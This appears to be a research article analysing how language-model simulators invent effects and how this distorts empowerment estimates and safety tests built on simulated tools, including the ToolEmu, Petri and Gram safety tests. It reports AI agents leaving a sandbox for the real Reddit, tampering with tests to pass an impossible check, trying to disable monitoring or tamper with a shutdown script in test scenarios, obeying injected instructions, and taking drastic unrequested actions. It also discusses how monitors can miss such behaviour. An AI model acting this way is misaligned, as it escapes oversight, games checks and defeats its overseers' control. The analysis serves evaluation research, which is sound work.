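A model that sees only France's orders has to predict what the other six players do. Suppose it predicts that a German army stays where it is when France holds its position, but moves when France makes its hopeless attack. The two predicted boards then differ in where the German army stands. Germany wrote its orders without seeing France's, so France can't have caused this difference. But anyone who compares the two boards will count it as an effect of France's choice.

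When the fine-tuned models were given everyone's orders and didn't have to predict them, they invented a difference about 30% of the time instead of 52% to 60%. The remaining errors must come from working out the results of those orders.

Some errors in the harder version may not be mistakes about how the game works. Suppose a province is undefended in 70% of similar positions, but a rival defended it in this game. A model that doesn't know the rival's orders should guess that the French army gets in, and so predict a different board than if the army stayed put. That counts as an invented effect, because the rival's defense makes the board the same whether the army attacks or stays put. But the attack did have a good chance of making a difference before players revealed their orders. The rates of invented effects when the model is given all orders are therefore better evidence of false control.

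The GPT-6 models had those orders too, and their rates rose to between 83% and 90%. Random variation is part of the explanation. Ni and colleagues repeated 17 groups of identical prompts. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer every time in all 17 groups, but GPT-6-Sol did so in only three and GPT-6-Luna in two. If a model's answers to the same prompt vary, some of the differences between its answers to two different prompts are due to chance, not the orders.

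A second reason may be that the GPT-6 models left most of the other players' units in place when they saw only one player's orders, but tried to move all of them when they saw everyone's, which gave them many more chances to make a mistake. With one player's orders, the two models predicted an average of 3.4 and 3.9 differences between boards, close to the true figure of 3.9. With everyone's orders, they predicted 9.5 and 7.6. Nobody has tested this explanation. Ni and colleagues also ran both models with little reasoning and no map, so more thorough simulation might do better.

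More training data would probably help when all the orders are known. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 320,000 raised the share of movement rounds for which Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly from 31% to 88%. When it saw only one player's orders, the share stayed at about 2%. Ni and colleagues did not report how often the models trained on more data invented effects when they saw everyone's orders.

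### From invented differences to bits

As with the simulated replies to "wait", invented differences create false control only if they depend on the agent's action rather than on chance, so their share doesn't translate directly into bits of false control. If the model has the German army stay or move at random, with equal probability and independently for each prediction, two predicted boards will differ half the time, but France has 0 bits of control over that army. If the model instead has the army stay whenever France holds and move whenever France attacks, France has 1 bit of false control.

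The fine-tuned models gave the same answer whenever Ni and colleagues repeated a prompt, so the invented differences were not random. An evaluator who took the models' predicted boards as the results of the agent's orders would count these differences as control. An unknown part of the GPT-6 models' 83% to 90% is random and would average out over enough repetitions.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on models of robots, explains why it helps to hold everything but the action fixed. Its model starts with what happened after one action and adds only the predicted difference that another action would have made under the same friction, contacts and disturbances. Errors common to both predictions then roughly cancel. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be to imagine the other players' orders once and use them for both predictions. The German army would then do the same thing in both unless France's orders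 affected it, though the imagined orders could still be wrong.

The paper also proves that two models can give identical probabilities for the results of every action and still disagree about how often changing the action in a particular case would change the result. Suppose two buttons each turn on a red or a green light with equal probability. On any given occasion, the two buttons would always give the same colour in one world and opposite colours in another. Records of single presses look the same in both worlds, and the choice of button carries 0 bits of information about the colour in either, because nobody knows beforehand which button gives which colour. A test that changes one action while holding everything else fixed therefore measures something different from an empowerment calculation.

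### Plans that look better as the choice grows

Ni and colleagues also tested whether plans made inside the simulators would work in the real game. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, played one country for ten rounds. It succeeded if the country ended with at least as many supply centres, the places players compete to capture, as it started with.

DipNet succeeded in 65% of games when it played one country by the real rules. In games simulated by the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which saw only that country's orders, it succeeded in 83%, but the same orders succeeded in only 42% when replayed by the real rules. With GPT-6-Sol as the simulator, the figures were 84% and 40%. When Qwen3-8B saw every country's orders, success was 56% in simulation and 51% on replay. DipNet also played the opponents and always made the same choice on the same board, so a perfect simulator would have shown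 no gap between simulated and replayed success.

These gaps are success bias. Mistakes about other players can make an ordinary plan look much better than it is, even though DipNet did not search for weaknesses in the simulator. The gaps alone don't show that the country had more control inside the simulator.

In another experiment, the country did choose the orders with the best predicted result. In each movement round, DipNet proposed several sets of orders, and the language-model simulator predicted the board for each one. Ni and colleagues raised the number of candidates to as many as 32. When the simulator was given only the country's own orders, the predicted gain in supply centres grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not. This is the same selection effect as in the robot planners. When the simulator was given everyone's orders, choosing among ten candidates worked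 nearly as well as choosing with the real rules.

The study's other environment was Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. No program can show what would have happened there after a different trade, so Ni and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the average price changes that had followed similar trades. When the researchers reversed a trader's orders, the GPT-6 models usually predicted the right direction of price change, but the predicted change was on average 1.7 to 2.9 times as large as the comparison figure. The fine-tuned models got the size roughly right but the direction right only about half the time. The comparison figure may be wrong, because news can cause both a trade and the price change that follows it.

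### When invented effects are more likely

Supplying the rules and the state seems to help most, though few studies vary this while keeping everything else the same. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 text games, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the player had made progress or finished the game in 92.1% of cases with rules written by a language model, and in 61.5% without rules. Without rules, a simulator has to rely on what usually happens, and in stories and manuals people's actions usually work.

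A stored state matters because an action's effect may become visible only later. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file and tries to read it many steps later. The delete command may print nothing, so a simulator that relies on the transcript has little evidence that the file is gone. If the simulator prints the file's contents, the agent appears to have kept an option that it gave up. Their system, Trace2Env, infers rules from records of past interactions, keeps a separate list of what is currently true, and checks each proposed change before saving it. Actions that agents took in Trace2Env remained valid in the real environment more often than actions they took in simulators that used ordinary prompting.

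Even with the list of facts, Trace2Env still uses a language model, not an executable environment, to determine what each action does, and the records may not cover the rule that matters. For example, if no recorded user asked for administrator rights, the records can't show that such a request would be refused.

Fine-tuning helps when the simulator has the information that determines the result. In ALFWorld, the best prompted model predicted 77% of steps correctly after seeing three examples, compared with 99.9% for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. But in Diplomacy, fine-tuning can't supply other players' secret orders, and when the models saw only one player's orders, the fine-tuned ones invented effects more often than the prompted ones.

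Training data also matters. Liu and colleagues trained one small model only on tool calls that changed something. On calls that failed or changed nothing, it predicted the state correctly 96% of the time but got none of the replies right. It tended to report a successful change where the real tool returned an error or a short acknowledgement. After training on a mixture that included such calls, it got 73% of the replies to them right. The robot models that learned mainly from successful demonstrations had a similar weakness, but in Liu and colleagues' model the false success appeared in the message and mostly not in the predicted state.

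Other actors remain hard to predict even when a simulator is given more history. Fine-tuned Diplomacy models predicted the effects of one player's orders little better when they were also shown earlier rounds or the messages that players had sent each other. Simulated people can also be too helpful. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based world models by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which agents' success dropped sharply when the user was played by a model trained on 384,000 real conversations instead of a prompted GPT-4o. If a simulated colleague agrees to requests that a real one would refuse, the agent will appear to have options that it would not have with the real colleague.

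No set of recordings covers everything an agent might try in an open-ended environment. As agents explore, they reach states unlike any in the simulator's training data, and its replies drift from what a real environment would return. The survey calls this hallucination drift and treats it as an unsolved problem for simulators that write free text. One remedy it describes is to keep the state in a database and turn each tool call into a database query. The database then determines whether a record exists, instead of the language model, though someone still has to write the rules for who may change it.

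## What goes wrong when control is estimated from text transcripts?

Evaluators often have to estimate how much control a language-model agent had from only a transcript of its actions and the replies it received. Counting distinct outcomes in a transcript works badly because two replies can describe the same state in different words. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) introduces EELMA, a method for this problem. Its estimates are fairly good in small games, but in more realistic tasks they sometimes include differences that give the agent no useful control.

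EELMA estimates effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices carry about later states. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trained assistants to increase the influence of the person they were helping. The paper used people's actual behaviour because it had no samples of any other behaviour.

### From text to bits

The method has five steps:

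1. Pick a moment in a transcript and take what the agent observed, what it did next, and what it observed at some later step. The gap is random, and short gaps are more likely than long ones.
2. Turn each of these texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A pretrained language model does most of this work, and a small added network compresses the result to 32 numbers.
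3. Train a first score for how well a later observation fits the present one. Training mixes the true later observation with others from different transcripts and rewards the network for giving the true one the highest score.
4. Train a second score in the same way, but also give the network the agent's action.
5. Subtract the first score from the second and average the difference over many moments.

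This kind of training is called contrastive. If it works perfectly, the two scores are

first score = log₂ [P(later | now) / P(later)]

second score = log₂ [P(later | now, action) / P(later)]

and subtracting them cancels P(later), which is how common the later observation is overall.

Suppose an agent on a web page clicks each of two links half the time. The links lead to different pages, each of which makes up 1% of all later observations in the transcripts. The first score is log₂ (0.5/0.01), or 5.64, and the second is log₂ (1/0.01), or 6.64. The difference is 1 bit, which is correct for a choice between two links. If both links led to the same page, both scores would be 6.64 and the difference would be 0.

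### What the subtraction leaves behind

Contrastive training does not fix the absolute level of a score. It only compares candidate later observations for the same present observation and action. Adding 5 to the scores of all the candidates changes none of these comparisons, so the training has no reason to prefer one level to another. The average difference therefore contains an unknown leftover:

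estimate = effective empowerment + average of [C₁(now, action) − C₂(now)]

C₁ and C₂ are the arbitrary amounts in the second and first scores, respectively. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this leftover may not average to zero when the number of candidates is finite or training is imperfect. They state that, at the best possible solution, it disappears as the number of candidates grows without limit.

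That last statement seems to be wrong. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this type of training determines the probability ratio only up to an arbitrary factor, however many candidates are used. More candidates do bring the value of the training objective closer to the true information. If the true information is 2 bits, that value can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) shows the same contrast for a related objective, whose value approaches the true information while the best score still contains a free term. EELMA averages the scores, so it doesn't benefit from this improvement.

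This was less of a problem for the method that EELMA adapts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats the leftover as a constant, which is harmless when the aim is to find the best behaviour, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Its training also ran the comparison in the other direction, identifying which present observation and action fit a given later state. That should rule out a leftover that varies from one action to another. EELMA's published training objective lacks this reverse comparison, so the leftover could make one action look more influential than another. Ryu and colleagues propose correcting this by adding training cases in which none of the candidates is the true one. This fixes the level of the score, and it gave more accurate estimates than existing methods in tests where the true information was between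 2 and 10 bits.

EELMA also sometimes gives negative values, although true mutual information is never negative. A single difference between the scores can be negative, because an action is sometimes followed by something it made less likely. With correct scores and enough samples, the average is at least zero, so a negative average must come from too few samples, badly learned scores or the leftover.

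EELMA can overstate control as well as understate it, because its estimate is one approximate quantity minus another. Even if both quantities were lower bounds, their difference could be above or below the true value. Song and colleagues describe negative estimates as a lower bound that happens to fall below zero, but the subtraction doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

### Tests with a known answer

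Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games in which they could also estimate effective empowerment by counting states directly. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. Fixed boxes confined it to two squares in one version, it had an open route in another, and it could push the boxes out of the way in a third. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct counts. In Gridworld, the estimates were lowest for the confined agent and highest for the one that could push boxes.

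They then had a small language model reword the descriptions of the states, so that "the agent is at (2, 3)" might become "the agent sits comfortably at location (2, 3)". The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in bits:

| | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Direct counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

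Counting underestimates control when the wording of both the current state's description and the replies varies. In Gridworld, the average estimate fell from 0.134 bits with fixed wording to 0.011 bits with varied wording. Most descriptions occur only once, with one action, so there is no other action to compare and the count gives 0 bits. When only the replies are all different, counting overestimates control instead.

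The Tower of Hanoi results in the paper's appendix are less favourable to EELMA. The true average was 0.295 bits, but EELMA's average was only 0.025 bits when the wording varied. This 0.27-bit shortfall is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two figures come from different runs or weight the states differently. According to the appendix, EELMA only partly copes with varied wording. The rewording also sometimes damaged the description. One version turned a stack of disks numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 into "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

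Neither EELMA nor the direct count can separate the effect of an action from the effect of the agent's goal. Suppose an agent gets one of two tasks, writes "OK" before the first or "Sure" before the second, and then goes to a different page for each. The opening word predicts the page perfectly, so both methods would find 1 bit of information, although the word had no effect. This is the confounding described earlier, with the task as the hidden factor. In Gridworld, the observations listed the positions of the agent and the boxes but not the agent's goal, so a move to the right could predict a later position partly because the agent meant to keep going right. The agent does steer toward its goal, but some of the estimated effect of each move comes from later moves. Both methods make this error, so agreement between them doesn't rule it out.

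### Error messages that count as control

The clearest failure came from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools that read and change a database. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On airline tasks, both EELMA's estimates (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74) and the reward earned increased with model size. On retail tasks, the estimates fell as model size increased. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls, and the software returned different error messages. Because each message depended on the call, EELMA's estimate rose.

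Suppose an agent calls eight tools that don't exist, each equally often, and each error message repeats the name of the missing tool. The replies then carry 3 bits of information about the agent's choices, as in the earlier example with eight ways of saying "wait". Here the replies are genuine, so the agent does control which message appears, but all eight calls leave the database unchanged and give it no new options. If the outcome is defined as the state of the database, the agent has 0 bits of control.

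EELMA probably handles random rewording better than these error messages because its embedding network is trained to identify the true later observation. The network can learn to ignore wording that varies at random, since it doesn't help with that task. An error message that depends on the tool call does help, so training encourages the network to preserve the difference.

The theory behind the method also treats error messages too generously. Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of general ability, partly because of a theorem from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. In simplified form, it says that

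√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how strongly the agent's choices follow its reward, and e is about 2.72. An agent with a lot of control must therefore earn a certain amount of reward on average. But the theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, so a particular error message is as likely to be worth reaching as a completed exchange. It also assumes that the agent tends to choose actions that increase its reward, which is doubtful for a model that keeps calling tools that don't exist.

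Song and colleagues attribute the retail result to weak models, which passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. They treat the airline tasks, with pass rates of 28% to 34%, as a case where the method works. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks the right outcome is to leave the database alone, for instance when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. All three models passed fewer airline tasks than the do-nothing agent. Two rankings of three models would also agree by chance one time in six, so the airline result is weak evidence that EELMA measures ability.

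Simpler measures that only count variety did worse. Across the six combinations of model and task type in τ-bench, EELMA's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward, compared with −0.71 for a measure of how varied the visited states were. Six data points is a small sample, but subtracting the first score seems to remove some of the variety unrelated to the agent's choices.

### Leaving the sandbox

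*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on self-contained, working copies of websites so that changes to live sites don't affect the results. The copies include an online shop and a discussion site modelled on Reddit. In Song and colleagues' experiments, however, agents could also open addresses outside the copies. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B did so in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice the rate of any other model. Of its outside visits, 57% were to the real Reddit, 21% to a blank page and 18% to Reddit's help site.

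Qwen performed poorly on these tasks, but its estimated control was similar to that of GPT-4o-mini (0.42 bits) and o3 (0.39 bits). Song and colleagues attribute this to the outside sites, which gave the model more varied pages to reach. Recalculating the estimate without the 43 runs would test that explanation.

Unlike the choice between error messages, this control gave the agent new things to do. The browser really loaded the outside pages, and from there the agent could follow links that the sandbox doesn't contain. This didn't help with the assigned tasks, which the agent had to carry out on the copied site. An evaluator measuring ability would want to exclude these visits, while one checking the sandbox's security would want to know about them. Both would get the same number of bits, so they would need to look at the addresses to identify the visits.

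Song and colleagues call this behaviour "jailbreaking", but also describe it as confusion between the copy and the real site. *WebChallenger* (2026) reports the same confusion in other agents. The task mentions Reddit, the browser shows a local address, and the model concludes that it is in the wrong place and goes to the real site. *WebChallenger* fixed this by showing the model the real site's address and translating it back to the local one before the browser used it. Leaving the sandbox is therefore not good evidence that an agent is seeking more options.

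On the shopping tasks, too, models with higher estimated control did not earn more reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the models struggled there with reasoning about prices rather than with reaching the right pages. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the rank correlation between estimated control and reward was 0.39. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur about one time in seven.

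### Noticing a login

Song and colleagues also propose using EELMA to detect when an agent gains access to something important. They changed WebArena's shop-administration site so that it no longer logged agents in automatically. An agent had to find a page with the username and password, enter them, and then do its task. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of the 182 runs in which it could remember the previous step, but in none of the 20 runs in which it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini never logged in.

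For each action, they averaged the difference between the two scores. When they first averaged within each run, valid login entries had a mean of 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. The figures for individual entries were:

| | Valid entries | Invalid entries |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |

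The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a valid username is useless without a valid password. But valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, which their explanation doesn't predict. With only 22 invalid usernames, the test could also easily have missed a real difference.

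The true value for an action can't be negative, so the average estimate of −0.152 bits for invalid passwords is too low by at least 0.152 bits, nearly three-quarters of the estimate for valid passwords. The comparison between valid and invalid passwords still holds if the error is similar for both, but the error left after the subtraction may differ between them.

An action's score measures how different the future after that action is from the agent's usual future in the same situation, so even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether the action gives the agent more options. Suppose an agent does routine work seven times out of eight and deletes its own account the eighth time. Deleting the account scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and the routine work scores log₂ (8/7), or 0.19 bits, although deletion leaves the agent with almost no options. An agent that logs in every time it reaches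 the login page would score 0 bits for doing so, like the agent that always asks for administrator rights.

A monitor based on this score could therefore raise an alarm over an unusual mistake and miss an agent that breaks in reliably. Comparing the agent's effective empowerment on the pages before and after the login would be more direct. This could still miss powers the agent gained but doesn't use, because effective empowerment covers only what the agent does.

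The login was also part of the assigned work. The paper reproduces the standard instructions for its WebArena agents, which include the address of the password page. If the modified test used the same instructions, GPT-4o was following directions, and its high score was a sign of influence but not of a wish for access.

### When a language model writes the replies

In these experiments, code determined what happened on the websites and in the databases, but a language model played the customers in τ-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Nobody appears to have applied EELMA to an environment that a language model simulates entirely, so what follows is inference.

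EELMA's only input is the transcript. If a simulator accepts a wrong password and writes the same welcome page that a real site shows after a valid one, the two transcripts could be identical except for the password. The estimator has no record of which password the real site would accept. More transcripts from the same simulator would not help, nor would fixing the leftover in the scores.

If a simulated tool's output includes invented details that depend on how the agent words its commands, EELMA's estimate would probably rise, as it did with the error messages. This could happen even when every command is valid.

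A simulator that accepts any password could raise the estimate, as the false "granted" did, but it could also hide real control. Suppose an agent knows the valid password but mistypes it half the time. It really has 1 bit of control over whether it gets into the administration site, but the estimate from its transcripts is 0 because the simulator lets it in either way. Valid and invalid passwords would also get the same score, so the difference in scores that Song and colleagues propose to monitor would disappear.

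## How far can safety tests with simulated tools be trusted?

In some widely used safety tests, a language model writes the reply to each of the agent's tool calls, as in the server example, and no tool runs. This way, evaluators don't have to build working copies of banks, hospitals and smart locks.

### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach with ToolEmu, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolEmu as having 144 test cases, 36 toolkits and nine types of risk. The toolkits imitate services such as the payment app Venmo, a hospital records system and a city's traffic controls. In every test case, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important.

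A test runs as follows:

1. The agent reads the request and calls a tool.
2. A language model, the emulator, writes what the tool might have returned. In the original version this was GPT-4.
3. The agent reads the reply and acts again, until it finishes or gives up.
4. Another language-model prompt, the evaluator, reads the whole record and scores how safe and how helpful the agent was.

ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator, which is given notes on what the user's request leaves out and which actions would be risky. It uses them to create situations where the agent is more likely to fail. For example, if a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a smart lock, the emulator could return a contact list with two Alice Smiths to test whether the agent asks which one the user means or guesses.

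The second Alice Smith is invented but, unlike the false "granted", she isn't an error. Real contact lists contain duplicate names, and a test's designer can choose what the list contains. The lock's response to a command, however, should match how such locks work. If the real lock requires its owner to confirm every new visitor and the emulated one doesn't, the agent gains an option it wouldn't really have. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 such tests, lists the lack of any mechanism for enforcing safety as a weakness of emulation. Nothing blocks a forbidden action unless the emulator happens to write a refusal.

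Because the adversarial emulator is designed to create situations where agents are likely to fail, its failure rates also don't show how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents in a simulation, likewise states that its results measure how susceptible an agent is under controlled conditions, not how common failures are in deployment.

### What the 68.8% figure means

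Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported were valid real-world failures and 31.2% were not. The survey calls the 31.2% a "false positive rate", but that term means the share of runs without a real failure in which ToolEmu reported one.

The share of reported failures that are invalid can differ greatly from the false-positive rate, which is the share of fine runs that are reported as failures. Suppose ToolEmu reports failures in 240 of 1,000 runs, and 165 of the reports are valid and 75 are not. The invalid share is 75/240, or about 31%. If ToolEmu missed no real failures, the 835 runs without a valid report were fine, and the false-positive rate is 75/835, or about 9%. Now suppose it reports failures in 800 of the 1,000 runs, and 550 of the reports are valid and 250 are not. The invalid share is still about 31%, but only 450 runs were fine, so the false-positive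 rate is about 56%.

The safest agent in the original tests failed 23.9% of the time. If 68.8% of those failures were valid, the corrected figure would be about 16%. But the valid share is probably lower for a safe agent, because a safe agent has fewer real failures while the emulator and evaluator still make mistakes.

A report can be invalid because the emulator wrote something no real tool would return, or because the evaluator misread a harmless run. Only the first kind of error involves an invented consequence, and the 68.8% figure doesn't separate the two.

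Bonagiri and colleagues later ran ToolEmu on 12 newer models, with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, and tested the effect of telling agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Quitting is a sensible response to an ambiguous request, but it also ends the simulation before the emulator can invent a failure. Some of the safety gain may have come from avoiding these invented failures rather than real ones.

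### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) leaves more to the simulator. A researcher writes a short scenario description, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model writes everything that the tested model sees: the system prompt, the user's messages, the available tools and the result of each tool call. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceives the user or tries to preserve itself.

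One of the 111 original seeds describes a hospital where an AI system helps doctors choose treatments. The AI finds a memo showing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. It can use a command line to try to disable monitoring by editing a configuration file. If it tries, the auditor decides whether the command works. The model chooses to make the attempt, but anything it does with monitoring off depends on the auditor's decision, and a real hospital might not let it edit that file.

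Anthropic acknowledged that the invented tools were not fully realistic. Early auditors gave them vague names such as "analyze_documents", with no hint of how they might work. It also warned that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seeds are designed to provoke a given behaviour. It considered comparisons between models generally informative.

The second version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), was designed to give models fewer clues that they were in a test. Some clues, such as an unusual grant of authority, come from the task and are hard to remove without changing what the test is for. Others, such as inconsistent tool results, come from the environment. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in signs that Claude models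 recognised the test.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because some models missed the temptations, which the rewritten scenarios placed later and surrounded with mundane material. A lower score could therefore mean that a model did not notice the opportunity to misbehave.

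Version 3 of Petri came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). An add-on called Dish runs the tested model inside the software it would use in deployment, with that software's real system prompt and tool definitions. According to Meridian Labs, this leaves fewer ways for the simulated environment to differ from the real one. But Dish is not an executable environment, because the auditor still writes the tool results. For example, the real definition of a file-reading tool specifies the form of a request to read a file, but the auditor makes up the file's contents.

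### Does more realism change the result?

If unrealistic simulations make models look worse than they are, more realistic ones should lower the measured rate of misconduct. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* by giving the Petri auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

A judge model was shown an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit, and it would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. Across 50 audits in five scenarios, the real materials raised it from 4.6% to 32.8%.

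In each scenario, the tested model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. Kissane and colleagues counted how often the model tampered with the tests anyway. Making the simulation look much more realistic did not significantly change the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is known for this kind of cheating, the rate rose slightly, with large error bars. The misconduct therefore persisted, though 50 audits could easily miss a moderate change in either direction.

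The realism win rate measures how convincing a transcript is, so these results don't establish whether the simulated tools were accurate. In one scenario, Kissane and colleagues examined the judge's reasons for recognising audits. With real materials, the judge cited an overly clean environment less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often. They suggest that the auditor has more trouble keeping track of a real codebase because it is more complicated. A simulation can therefore become more convincing overall while its tool results get worse.

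Real materials helped much less when the scenario was strange. One such scenario gave the model information that a newer version was about to replace it and a chance to tamper with the shutdown script. The win rate was near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials then raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to misclassify real conversations as tests when they involved harmful requests, so a low win rate may partly reflect how unusual the subject is.

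Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that the effect of realism differs between models. In their method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows the realism win rate with ordinary Petri and with this method, and the change in a general score for concerning behaviour.

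| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined audits were subtler and more gradual for all the models, but the models responded differently. In ordinary Petri, much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour involved drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, typically when there was documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no one to consult. The refined audits never combined these three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in ordinary Petri but went along with similar harm in the refined audits, where it was buried in routine work. The refined audits changed the scenarios as much as the accuracy of the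 simulation, so the comparison doesn't show which way simulator errors push the results.

The method may also miss some false "granted" replies. If the auditor and the tested model both predict that a server will agree to a polite request, the copy that picks the best draft may rate "granted" as the most realistic reply.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power to make more attempts. They let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation, and picked the branch with the most concerning behaviour. The selected branches were more concerning than the refined audits but on average far less realistic. Their extra length may explain some of the drop in realism. But selecting the most alarming of many simulated runs should also favour runs that look alarming because of a simulator's mistake, much as a planner favours actions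 whose results its model overestimates.

One result suggests that simulated tests may overstate how often agents misbehave. In Gram, a system like Petri for testing Gemini agents, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because both changes were made together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Do realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour?

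Li and colleagues conclude the opposite in their survey. They argue that researchers consistently find more unsafe behaviour in more realistic test environments, so results from simulated ones may be dangerously optimistic. As their main example, they compare a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with rates of 50% to 86% in *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), where agents use real tools inside an isolated container.

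This comparison doesn't control for task or model. OpenAgentSafety used its own 356 tasks and tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all newer than ToolEmu's original results. The figures also measure different things. The 23.9% is for the safest agent alone, while the 50% to 86% is the range across the models tested and covers only tasks that presented a safety risk.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to "security by incompetence", other researchers' term for agents looking safe because they aren't capable enough to do damage. If that is right, newer models could look less safe than older ones in the same environment, with no difference in realism.

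The newer ToolEmu results suggest that realism may not be needed to explain the gap. Bonagiri and colleagues tested four models that OpenAgentSafety also tested. When the models had no option to quit, GPT-4o's average safety score was 0.89 out of 3. If more than 45% of its runs had scored 2 or more, the average would have been higher, so at least 55% scored below 2. The same calculation gives at least 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 11% for GPT-5. Scores below 2 may not all count as unsafe, depending on the scoring rules, and the evaluator was not the original one. Still, with simulated tools, three of the four models did badly in about half of their runs or more.

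Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks, so at least the models are the same across the comparison. ODCV-Bench, which runs in a container, tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. AgentHarm, which runs in a simpler sandbox, tests whether they carry out harmful requests. Of the 11 models with results on both, ten had a higher unsafe rate in the container. But the two benchmarks test different kinds of failure, so the difference in rates may have nothing to do with the container.

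The other two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, are closer in subject, since both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed them in 100% of cases on AgentDojo, which runs in a container, and in none on InjecAgent, which doesn't. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following every instruction, including malicious ones, but that doesn't explain why the same models obeyed none on InjecAgent. An inverted AgentDojo score would also produce this pattern. The survey calculates the AgentDojo figure as one minus a "security" score, and by that figure Grok 4.20 is the safest model, although it is the least safe on both ODCV-Bench and AgentHarm. If the score is inverted, correcting it would make Grok the least safe on all three, and the three leading models would no longer look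 less safe in the container.

None of those four benchmarks uses a language model to emulate the tools, and only one of the survey's 40 does. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks with simulated and with real tools, and score both by the same rules. The survey has no such comparison, so it doesn't show that simulated tools hide unsafe behaviour. Simulated tools plausibly could hide it, since language models often left out the effects of tool calls in the tests described earlier. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's records looks harmless if the simulated database still contains them.

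### When the tested model notices

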